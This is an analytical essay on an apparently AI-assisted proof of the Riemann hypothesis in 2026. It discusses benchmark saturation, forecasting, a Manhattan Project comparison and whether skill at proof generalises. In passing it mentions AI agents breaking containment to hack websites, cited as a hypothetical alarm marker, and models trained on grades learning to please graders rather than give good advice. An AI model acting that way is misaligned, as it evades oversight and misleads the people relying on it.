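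In the note, Alpöge calls the precise timing "horrible". He says everything came together late on a Sunday night, and he then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask whether he could announce it. He says there was "a constraint to respect" but does not explain it. It presumably had to do with the offering. He takes sole responsibility for being unwilling to wait longer.

There is little reason to doubt that Alpöge is sincere, because by praising Claude so lavishly he gives up some of the credit for the proof. But he could still overrate the product he works with, especially after six weeks of all-nighters, and outsiders can't check his account of who did what as they checked the proof. If Anthropic published his exchanges with Claude from 6 October to 16 November, number theorists could see who first proposed each idea.

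## Why an open problem was chosen over a benchmark

In his essay, Wang used a benchmark, the AIME contest, to date the start of the change to December 2024, and then an open problem to mark its latest stage. Lichtenberg quotes him as saying it was "hard to overstate the magnitude" of the discovery. The press reports give no reason for the switch, but one likely reason is that AI models had been approaching the maximum scores on benchmarks.

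### How benchmarks run out

OpenAI reported in September 2024 that GPT-4o solved 12% of that year's AIME questions on average, and that o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, solved 74%. In December it reported 96.7% for o3, the next such model. That is 29 of the 30 questions in the year's two papers, so a later model could improve on it by only one question.

A benchmark in this state is saturated. According to Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, this means that the top models score close to the highest level yet seen and that the gaps between them are no larger than chance would produce. They measure it with an index

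S = exp(−R²)

where R is the gap between the best model and the fifth best, divided by the standard error of that gap. (They calculate the error as if a test of n questions had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate the results.) Suppose the best model solves 29 of 30 AIME questions and the fifth best solves 27. S is then about 0.82, and they class anything from 0.7 upwards as highly saturated. If the fifth best solved only 15, S would be about 0.01, and the contest would still be useful for comparing models.

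Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more for saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence for this is thin.

Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI among the benchmarks that were still difficult for AI models, but its later versions show how quickly that can change. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3%. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

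ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles of earlier versions with small interactive environments that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later best score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12% | 96.7% | Under a year |
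| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% | 95.8% | 18 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | Under 1% | 100% | 8 months |
| MathArena's research tests | Just under 20% | 80.6% | About a year |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 using a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, below the 79% that Mowshowitz gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Whether the benchmark is close to saturation therefore depends on the software around the model. A proof avoids this dispute because its correctness does not depend on the software used to produce it.

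The last row of the table comes from MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes how MathArena retired its contest tests and began writing questions from recent research papers, but these questions soon became too easy as well. In August 2026 it started to concentrate on open questions that a new paper had just settled, and 25 of that month's 57 final-answer questions came from such papers. The benchmark is now close to a set of open problems, and the main difference is that someone has to solve each problem before models can be tested on it.

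Saturation is not always a defect, because a score near the ceiling of a well-designed test may show that the models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues point out. Wang read the AIME results this way. But the test can't show how far beyond that task the models have gone.

### What an open problem offers

A model can do well on an old contest because its training data include the solutions, but there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to memorise.

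Even a new and creative proof can owe a lot to techniques that people developed and published. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects mathematicians' responses to the papers that OpenAI released on 6 October. One of the mathematicians, Roman Sauer, called the solutions to two problems "deeply creative" and recognised a favourite trick of his own in both, though he considered the problems extremely different.

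An open problem can also test abilities beyond those of the people who set the test. Dekoninck and colleagues can ask only questions that some paper has already answered. Computers can check a formal proof even if nobody knows the answer beforehand, and in November they confirmed Alpöge's proof before any expert could follow it.

Many of the best number theorists tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is some evidence of its difficulty. Its age is weaker evidence. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used conjectures listed on Wikipedia to estimate how long such problems stay open. The times fit an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years. On that curve, 31% of notable conjectures would still be open after 167 years, so the Riemann hypothesis was old but not exceptionally old. The curve also implies that a conjecture's chance of being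 resolved in the next year is about 0.7%, whether it is one year old or 150. AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the data.

The result is also worth having for its own sake, unlike the answer to an AIME question. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, some practical.

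### The lack of intermediate scores

A model's score on a benchmark can rise gradually, say from 40% to 60%, whereas the Riemann hypothesis has a single yes-or-no answer. Number theorists did have one graded measure of progress, the share of non-trivial zeros they had proved lie on the critical line. Norman Levinson reached one third in 1974, and others had reached about 41.6% by 2020. Claude's partial result of August 2026 raised the share to 67.2%, a gain in one step about three times as large as the one people made between 1974 and 2020.

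This was strong evidence of mathematical ability but weak evidence that a full proof was coming. Even showing that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have settled the hypothesis, because that percentage is a limit over higher and higher zeros. Infinitely many zeros could still lie off the line, just as there are infinitely many perfect squares even though, in the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are not perfect squares.

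A better warning came on 6 October. *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event* (Häggström, 2026) mentions a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis among OpenAI's papers. This is the weaker claim that Θ, the exponent that measures the error in the estimated number of primes, is less than 1, while the full hypothesis is that Θ is exactly 1/2. Tim Santens told Proofs and Prompts that he had considered the result "complete science fiction". Anyone who saw this paper had six weeks' notice that the full hypothesis might be within reach.

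### Reliability and reuse

A solved problem also does not show how often the same system fails. In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems on which nobody had improved the main result for at least a decade. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's figure of roughly $2,000 for the tokens (the units of text a model processes) needed to find the solutions. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that money on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%, and reported that the company had also tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems.

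The October release included the number of problems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems and produced results on 372 of them, or 9%. The model fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all the problems it attempted. The public record on the Riemann hypothesis is far too small to give a success rate. It consists of one success and at least one earlier failure, the summer attempt that produced the partial result on the zeros.

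Benchmarks measure reliability much better than an open problem does. One of MathArena's tests gives models false statements to prove, usually ones that a recent paper has refuted. On the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved one, while Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with publicly available weights, sometimes did. A researcher deciding whether to trust a model's next proof would learn more from this test than from Alpöge's archive. Other tests, such as Humanity's First Exam, measure whether models are consistently right on questions that people find easy.

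A famous problem can also serve as a marker only once. Tao (2026) wrote in September that AI and its users were using up the supply of good open problems without renewing it. Anyone can make up a new problem, such as finding the 10^10^10th digit of π, but most of these teach mathematicians nothing. Good markers are even scarcer, because a new problem has no history of failed attempts from which to judge its difficulty.

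Epoch AI's *Open Problems* is a compromise between the two kinds of marker. It is a benchmark made of problems that were unsolved when Epoch AI chose them, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August, Understanding AI reported a score of 3 out of 50, mostly on the less interesting problems. The benchmark gives a success rate, and models can't memorise the answers in advance, but it excludes problems whose solutions a program can't check.

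### Whether people named the problem in advance

Someone who picks a sign after the event can always pick an impressive one. If AI solves 30 famous problems out of 500, commentators can choose the most famous of the 30 and call it the decisive sign. Agreeing on the sign beforehand makes this harder.

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky calls the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and says people had named it as such over the last three decades. With earlier results, he writes, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. But he does not treat the proof as a sign that the danger itself has arrived. He compares it to a private company producing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, when a weapon needs 90%.

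Earlier statements partly support him. Sutherland's remark at the 2024 Harvard workshop is a clear example. In a July 2026 online discussion about why newspapers paid so little attention to AI's mathematical results, one participant also predicted that the Riemann hypothesis would be different, provided the AI proved it instead of finding a counterexample, because mathematicians would not stop talking about it. But this was mainly a prediction about publicity, and a result can be ideal for persuading the public while being only moderate evidence that superintelligence is arriving.

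In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and if AI solved major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems". Six of those problems were open at the start of 2026. If each had an independent 10% chance of being solved in a given period, the chance that at least one would be solved was 47%, so solving any Millennium problem is a much weaker marker than solving the Riemann hypothesis. The broader standard had also been met before November, as Aaronson was writing on 15 September, after OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

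The figure of three decades is therefore hard to confirm from these examples. The Riemann hypothesis was certainly on people's lists, often at the top, but at least some of those lists included other items.

### Moving the test

Aaronson mainly criticizes people who keep changing their minds about what would count. He calls this a "neverending shell game" in which they ask to be woken when AI does a particular thing, and once it does, they say nobody ever doubted it and name something else. His test is to imagine sending the news of the past few weeks back twenty years, and to ask whether it would have looked like the beginning of a singularity, a period of runaway change driven by AI. He answered yes two months before the Riemann proof.

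Comparing people's reactions now with what they said in 2006 is a good test of honesty. Anyone who said then that a solved Millennium problem would be alarming should explain why they aren't alarmed now. The comparison is a weaker test of whether alarm is justified, because people in 2006 knew less about how AI would develop. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. After Deep Blue won without it, they could reasonably conclude that chess had been a bad marker.

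A sceptic might say the same about the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps because formal proofs are unusually easy to check. Changing the marker is fair if the sceptic explains what was wrong with the old one and commits to a new one before AI reaches it. Without that commitment, Aaronson's complaint is justified.

In July 2025, after AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not." Willison (2025) quotes his explanation that Olympiad contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. Litt suspected that the obstacles included long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards, and that many of them also kept AI from doing other jobs.

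Litt added that some of these obstacles might soon be gone. Still, his remark makes the proof more informative, because if the same obstacles block research mathematics and other work, overcoming them in mathematics is a reason to expect progress elsewhere. That inference is weaker because Alpöge may have supplied some of the planning and because Lean makes the reward in mathematics unusually clear.

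### The forecasts

Between July and the week before the proof, the Metaculus forecast moved from the 2040s to about 2035. That period included Claude's partial result and the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, yet the forecast date was still about nine years away.

Claude's forecast was no better. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange, posted by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude gave an effort of this kind a 0.05% chance of succeeding within 40 days and called any figure above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". At the half-life that AI Impacts found, a notable conjecture has about a 0.08% chance of being resolved in any 40-day period. Claude's estimate was therefore close to the historical rate for human mathematicians, as if AI had made no difference.

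After the proof, some forecasters seem to have made the opposite mistake. The P versus NP problem asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week, a betting market's implied chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but the new price was an overreaction.

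The gap between 2035 and 2026 is a poor measure of how remarkable the proof was, because part of it came from forecasters being slow to take in the results of the preceding months.

### One of a run

Those results make the Riemann proof look much less isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. It found that 32 were resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, while the previous record for a full year was four.

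Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. The count also undermines the attempt to play down the run by saying that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes come from a wide search with little general insight.

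Mentions measure attention rather than difficulty. A problem may appear in many papers because it is easy to state or useful as an assumption, and the count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as the hundredth-ranked problem. djbinder attributes the recent solutions to AIs and to people with heavy AI assistance, so the total does not show what AI can do alone. A count made this early may also need correction. By 10 October, four days after its release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in frontier mathematics.

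A different ranking gives a broadly similar picture, so the run of results does not seem to be an artefact of counting mentions. For ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), language models compared pairs of problems and judged which was more important. ProofAtlas warns that the list is not an expert consensus, and AI models are an odd choice of judge for a question about AI's achievements. But Leech and colleagues report that the October release alone included results on 90 of the 500 problems.

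Most of these results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each of the October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing. The Navier–Stokes solution was an exception, and Aaronson puts its cost at $15 million or more. The Riemann proof was closer to the Navier–Stokes solution, since it took an expert six weeks. It also stands out because people had named the hypothesis beforehand and so many mathematicians had failed to prove it. But the proof came from the same few months and the same kind of model as the other results, and Alpöge started from one of OpenAI's October results.

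The 32 problems are not independent pieces of evidence. If a single improvement in the models made most of the solutions possible, the later ones mainly confirm that the improvement was real. But they do show that the Riemann proof was not a fluke, which the proof alone could not show.

### How far the proof should change someone's mind

The force of a marker depends on how likely the event would have been if the thing it is supposed to signal were not coming. The rule is easiest to state in odds:

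new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if superintelligence is near ÷ chance if it is not)

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone thought there was a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI would surpass the best humans in nearly every field within five years. Suppose also that, if this was going to happen, the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis during 2026 was only 40%, because even very capable models might not have got to the problem yet.

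If the chance of a proof would otherwise have been 5%, the ratio is 40 ÷ 5 = 8. The odds become 8 to 4, and the 20% rises to 67%. Other values for the second chance give very different answers:

| Chance of a proof in 2026 if superintelligence is not near | Basis for the figure | The 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | The historical rate for notable conjectures | 93% |
| 5% | Roughly the Metaculus forecasts, if every year is equally likely | 67% |
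| 15% | A compromise between the forecasts and djbinder's count | 40% |
| 30% | About the share of djbinder's top 100 that fell in six months | 25% |

In the first row, AI has no effect on mathematics unless superintelligence is near, which is not credible after August. In the last row, the Riemann hypothesis is no harder than a typical problem in the top 100, which is too generous to the sceptics. Something like the third row seems most reasonable, though the 40% and the 20% are invented and a reader could defend quite different values.

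The calculation also depends on what a person already knew. Someone who had followed the results since August had probably raised their estimate above 20% before November, and should not count those results again when the proof arrives. Someone who first heard about AI mathematics on 20 November should change their mind by more, because they also have to account for the other 31 problems.

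## The atomic bomb as "a homework problem"

Wang thought the proof was the hardest thing people have ever done, which is a separate claim from its being very surprising. According to Lichtenberg, he wrote that building an atomic bomb is "a homework problem compared to the Riemann Hypothesis". The line came in a passage about the magnitude of the discovery, so he probably meant to convey scale rather than give a considered judgement on the history of physics. Still, if even the bomb was easy by comparison, two of his premises look more plausible: that the proof is the hardest intellectual feat yet (premise 1) and that most other work demands less intellect (premise 3).

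The word "building" is Lichtenberg's paraphrase, and the quotation starts after it. Wang may have meant producing a bomb or designing one, and his remark is much easier to defend if he meant designing one.

### Seven years and 167 years

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered uranium fission in December 1938, and Los Alamos scientists tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later, on 16 July 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for about 25 times as long, from 1859 to 2026.

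However, these two periods start at different stages. The seven years begin with the discovery that made a bomb possible, while the 167 begin when Riemann stated the problem. The bomb took 40 years if we count from 1905, when Einstein's formula E = mc² implied that matter contains enormous amounts of energy. The proof took 41 days if we count from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published the result that Alpöge built on.

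Before fission was discovered, leading physicists were about as pessimistic as number theorists were in May 2026. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, Gosling (2010) recounts that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of practical atomic energy as "moonshine". Einstein compared the experiments of the time to shooting in the dark at scarce birds. In 1934 Enrico Fermi split uranium atoms in the laboratory without recognising what he had done. Once physicists understood fission, their estimates of the difficulty changed within months. Experts can know that a problem is hard without knowing how hard it will be once somebody has the key idea.

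The bomb may also be the wrong comparison for premise 1. Its makers inherited relativity, quantum theory and the discovery of the neutron from earlier physicists. Any of these is a more natural candidate for the hardest intellectual feat than the engineering work of building the bomb. Even if the proof was harder than that engineering, it may not have been harder than the earlier physics.

### Where the money and the people went

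The Manhattan Project, the American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, had cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. That is roughly $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* divides the total by site:

| Part of the project | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
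| Raw materials | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Overhead and heavy water plants | $64 million | 3% |

The two sites that produced the uranium and plutonium received 84% of the money. Los Alamos, where J. Robert Oppenheimer's physicists worked, received 4%, and about half of that seems to have gone to construction and other start-up costs.

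The workforce was divided in a similar way. The historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to give a peak of 125,310 employees in mid-1944, of whom a couple of thousand at most were at Los Alamos. The National Park Service's *Science & Engineering of the Manhattan Project* puts the total at well over 600,000 people, from janitors to scientists. Wellerstein found a similar number of hires, about 610,000, up to the end of 1946, but his figure includes people who joined after the war and may count some workers twice. Turnover was also very high, with about a fifth of construction workers at Hanford leaving every month. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the wartime bombs.

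*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) suggests that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of science. Oppenheimer made a similar point in 1945, when he told Congress that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". The clearest example is Germany, whose physicists were wrong about several things but, in Wellerstein's view, not very far behind. Germany came nowhere near a bomb because it never turned their knowledge into an industrial programme. Britain did important theoretical work but, as Gosling notes, could not spare the resources for a full programme during the war.

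Wellerstein also explains why people remember the bomb as a triumph of physics. The physics was the least secret part, so the official account focused on it and left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering. Anyone who compares the bomb with a theorem, as if both were mainly feats of thought, relies on that incomplete account.

The budget doesn't measure how much hard thinking each part of the project took, though. A few physicists are cheap to employ, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis cost almost nothing compared with a uranium plant. The industrial side took thought too, since engineers at Oak Ridge had to make processes work on a scale that nobody had tried before. Wang might call this know-how instead of intelligence, but the project could not have succeeded without it.

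### The Nth Country Experiment

A secret experiment at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California provides the best evidence for Wang's remark. In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with recent doctorates and no experience of weapons work, to produce a credible design for a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory wanted to find out whether a country with limited resources could produce such a design. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because nobody knew which country would be next to get the bomb, or how many would follow.

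National Security Archive (2025) published records showing that the laboratory let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could accidentally give them a hint through a facial expression. The physicists completed their report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, which is less than a single doctorate in physics usually takes. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer at Livermore, later told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

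This supports Wang on the bomb's design. No three novices had ever come close to proving the Riemann hypothesis from the published literature, and many of the best mathematicians had tried.

The comparison is less fair to the physicists of the 1940s. A homework problem has already been solved, so the student can assume it is solvable. Dobson and his colleagues were in this position, and they acknowledged its advantages over wartime Los Alamos. They knew a bomb could be built, and they could read twenty years of later publications. The Los Alamos scientists, who were not sure a bomb was possible, are better compared with Alpöge and Claude, who also did something for the first time. The Livermore group is more like three new number theory PhDs who know that a chain of theta lifts worked and have to reconstruct the proof without seeing it. They might succeed, and the Riemann hypothesis would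 then also be a homework problem in this sense.

Frank said the Livermore physicists were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three could have succeeded. He also thought it was much harder to pass on real understanding of such work than to hand over blueprints.

Above all, they produced a report, not a bomb. According to the National Security Archive, the major expense in the experiment's cost estimate was making the plutonium, and the estimate included several hundred staff to run the plants. Access to such material is still the greatest barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Wang's remark is therefore fair for designing a bomb in 1964, but not for designing the first one, and it has little bearing on the work of building one.

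### Different kinds of difficulty

In the words that Tahir quotes, Wang ranked the proof by "sheer intellectual might and strength". He would presumably accept that the bomb was harder in other ways:

| Kind of difficulty | Riemann hypothesis | First atomic bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Time unsolved | 167 years | Under 7 years after the discovery of fission |
| New ideas | A way to imitate multiplicity for whole numbers | Many, mostly in engineering and chemistry |
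| People | Generations of individuals, then Alpöge and Claude | About half a million |
| Dependence on experiment | Almost none | Constant |
| Cost of an error | Low | High |

Intelligence alone can do less when a problem depends on experiments. Gosling explains that physicists in 1940 could not settle whether a uranium bomb was possible because nobody had yet produced the enriched samples needed for the experiments. A cleverer physicist could have designed better experiments but would still have had to wait for the samples. Alpöge and Claude had no such wait because they needed only a computer.

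The cost of an error matters because it determines how many attempts someone can afford. Claude tried 650 ideas that failed during its summer attempt on the hypothesis, and each cost some computing time. The Manhattan Project produced four nuclear devices by August 1945, at an average cost of $5 billion each in 1996 prices, according to Brookings. At that price, 650 failures would have cost about as much as the entire American war effort. (Most of the money went on plants, so further bombs would have been far cheaper than the first four, but nobody could have afforded to work by trial and error on that scale.)

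Combining these difficulties into a single score requires deciding how much each should count. Suppose a judge gives the hypothesis 10 out of 10 for time, 10 for ideas, and 1, 0 and 1 for the other three. The bomb gets 2 for time, 7 for ideas, and 10, 10 and 9 for the rest. Two sets of weights, neither of them wrong, then give opposite results. With equal weights, the bomb is harder, by 38 to 22. If time and ideas count three times as much as the others, the hypothesis is harder, by 62 to 56.

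Wang avoids this problem in premise 1 by counting only intellectual difficulty, which is reasonable when ranking intellectual feats. But this restriction weakens premise 3. He wants to conclude that AI can do most other work, and that work may be hard because it requires experiments, risks expensive mistakes or involves thousands of people, even if the ideas are simpler.

### Measuring difficulty by time

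Intellectual difficulty is also hard to measure by itself. Daniel Litt, the mathematician who doubted in 2025 that an AI proof of the hypothesis was on the horizon, thinks the most obvious measure, how long people take, is a poor one. In an interview that predates the major AI results of 2026, he told Epoch AI that professional mathematicians would take longer than the best students to solve many Olympiad problems. The students are highly motivated and know that a limited set of techniques will be enough. The professionals' slower times would not mean that the problems are harder than research.

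Human time is an even worse measure when an AI does much of the work. The Livermore design took three person-years, and Alpöge spent six weeks on the proof. By this measure, designing the bomb was 26 times as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, which is the opposite of what Wang believes.

Litt suggested that the best way to judge difficulty may be to look at the finished proof, but he warned that people can dismiss whatever a machine has just done as easy. They could do this to the Riemann proof if mathematicians keep shortening it. But a short proof can be very hard to find, just as a combination lock takes a second to open with the right number and days without it. Premise 1 is about how hard the proof was to find. The many failed attempts are better evidence of that than the proof's length, though they cannot show that it was harder to find than relativity.

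Even within mathematics, ability is hard to measure on a single scale. Litt described research as a "high-dimensional skill". He believes some mathematicians who are much better than him overall probably couldn't have proved his theorems as quickly, because they think differently.

### Tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines

A ranking of problems by how hard people find them may not apply to machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. One explanation is that skills such as walking and recognising faces feel effortless because they evolved over millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent and feels harder.

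The Manhattan Project depended on both kinds of skill. Most people would say Oppenheimer's work was far more intellectually difficult than a pipefitter's at Oak Ridge. But the pipefitter's job might be harder for a machine, because it involves moving around a half-finished building and dealing with parts that don't fit. Premise 3 ranks work by how much intellect it demands of people. To reach premise 4, that the models are or soon will be intelligent enough for other work, Wang needs to rank work by how hard it is for the models.

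This is a weaker objection to his argument about AI research, most of which takes place on computers. Which tasks are hard for machines can also change quickly. In the same interview with Epoch AI, Litt judged the models much better at proving inequalities than at algebraic geometry or number theory. He thought the models had more training data on inequalities and could explore them by writing code. Their most famous success, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, soon came in number theory, one of the areas where he had considered them weak. Moravec's observation is a good reason not to assume that the models can do everything people find easier than the proof, but it doesn't show which tasks will remain hard for them.

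### Intellectual difficulty and practical effect

Even if Wang is right that the bomb was an easier problem than the Riemann hypothesis, it changed the world far more. Gosling's history opens with a survey from the turn of the millennium in which journalists and historians ranked the dropping of the bomb and the surrender of Japan as the top story of the twentieth century. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far had no comparable effect outside mathematics, and it may never have one. A solution's effect depends on what people can do with it, not on how intellectually deep the problem was.

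The comparison is a reason to take Wang's forecast of faster weapons research seriously. The bomb did not require anyone to be more brilliant than Riemann, so AI could become dangerous before it is more brilliant than any human. If models can now do harder intellectual work than designing a bomb, a lack of intelligence is unlikely to protect people from the next technology of that kind.

If the most consequential tasks are often not the most difficult ones, the proof is also less useful as a marker. AI could become able to do those tasks long before it proves the hardest theorem, or long afterwards if they depend on factories and experiments, so people couldn't use the date of the proof to predict when the change would come. An observer in 1943 who wanted to know how close the United States was to a bomb would have learned little from the latest physics papers. Oak Ridge's electricity supply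 would have been a better clue, because it reached about 0.9% of all the power generated in the country, according to figures Wellerstein cites.

The Manhattan Project supports Wang on premise 5, that the missing know-how, plumbing and experimentation can be supplied. Practical obstacles took up most of the project's money and nearly all its people, yet the United States overcame them within three and a half years of President Roosevelt's decision to go ahead. Such obstacles may not delay a government or a rich company for long if it wants something badly enough.

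But such obstacles can also last for decades when people want to keep them in place. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Four years later the Livermore physicists had shown that a small team could design a bomb, which made his warning look even more plausible. Today there are nine nuclear powers. Treaties, alliances, governments' own choices, and controls on uranium and plutonium explain part of this. The bomb spread much more slowly than the ease of designing one would suggest, which fits Wang's later insistence that the path to superintelligence is not inevitable.

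### The comparison with enriched uranium

Yudkowsky also made a nuclear comparison, but his was about the material for a bomb. He likened the proof to a huge stock of 15% enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the form a bomb needs, and enrichment raises that share. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky accepted that someone could say such a stock poses no immediate danger. He worried that "the process line may generalize, to an extinction-level threat", and that nobody could predict how soon.

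Yudkowsky's comparison is better than Wang's in one respect, because it does not depend on how difficult the theorem was. A stock of partly enriched uranium is alarming mainly because its owner has a working plant and can keep enriching it. Yudkowsky was less interested in the theorem than in the methods used to prove it, which he expected to make AI very good at anything that can be definitively tested, including improving AI itself. He also chose the right part of the nuclear story, since producing fissile material was the main obstacle to building a bomb.

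The weakness of the comparison is that enrichment is measured on a single scale and AI has no equivalent. Inspectors who find that a sample is at 15% know what 90% would be and that the same process leads there. Yudkowsky chose the figure of 15% for AI himself, and someone who thinks that skill at proof is a specialised ability could reply that the company has produced a large amount of some other metal. Physicists also understand why an enrichment plant can keep going, whereas people have to look at how the models perform outside mathematics to find out whether the methods behind the proof will work as well there.

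## Whether skill at proof carries over to other fields

Wang's argument works outside mathematics only if the ability that produced the proof is useful in other fields (premise 4) and people can supply whatever the models still lack there (premise 5). How far the ability carries over depends partly on how the models acquired it.

### Training on answers a computer can check

A language model first learns by predicting text that people have written. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards right answers. In one common version, the model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts with a positive result more likely and those with a negative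 result less likely.

Suppose the model gets 2 of 8 attempts right. The average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all 8 attempts are right or all 8 are wrong, each counts for 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time, and harder ones as it improves.

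Developers can train a model without showing it good solutions, as long as they have a way to recognise one, so the model can become better than the people who train it. Recognising a solution is unusually easy in mathematics, where a program can compare a final answer with the known one or check a proof in Lean. These checks are exact, and developers can run them millions of times at almost no cost. AI companies publish little about how they train their strongest models, but much of Claude's skill at proof probably came from this kind of training.

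Few other fields offer feedback as good as proof checking does. If a check takes ten seconds, one computer can run about 3 million a year, while a laboratory whose experiments each take a month gets 12 results.

Medical feedback is noisy as well as slow. If one treatment works for 50% of patients and another for 55%, a single recovery is almost no evidence of which is better. A trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A model that learned from one patient at a time would often draw the wrong conclusion.

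In other work, the only check is someone's opinion. Developers can have people or another model grade essays or business plans, and then train on the grades. But the model learns to produce what the graders like, which may be confident writing instead of good advice. Graders may also disagree about what counts as success for a school curriculum or a peace proposal.

### Two ways for skill to spread

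Developers could reuse the training method in other fields by writing new programs to check the model's work. What a model learned from mathematics, such as how to break a problem into parts or when to abandon an approach, could also help it with other kinds of problems.

Yudkowsky was thinking of the training method when he predicted that AI would become very good at anything people can definitively test. This includes fields where results can't be checked immediately, as long as there is a large archive of settled cases. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, lists weather forecasting, coding and mathematics as fields that AI has changed. Nobody can check tomorrow's forecast today, but a model can train on decades of weather records.

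The usual reply is that most valuable work can't be tested so cleanly, even with an archive. A company that launches a product finds out how well it sold but not how well a different product would have sold. A diplomat negotiates a particular treaty only once. A model can learn something from records of such work, as people do, but it can't try the same case 8 times and compare the results. If developers build a simplified test instead, the model may get better at the test than at the work.

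It is harder to find out whether the ability itself spreads. Before the main results of 2026, Daniel Litt saw little sign of it spreading even within mathematics. He told Epoch AI that models made a real attempt at questions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. In algebraic geometry, he said, they knew an enormous amount but mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two.

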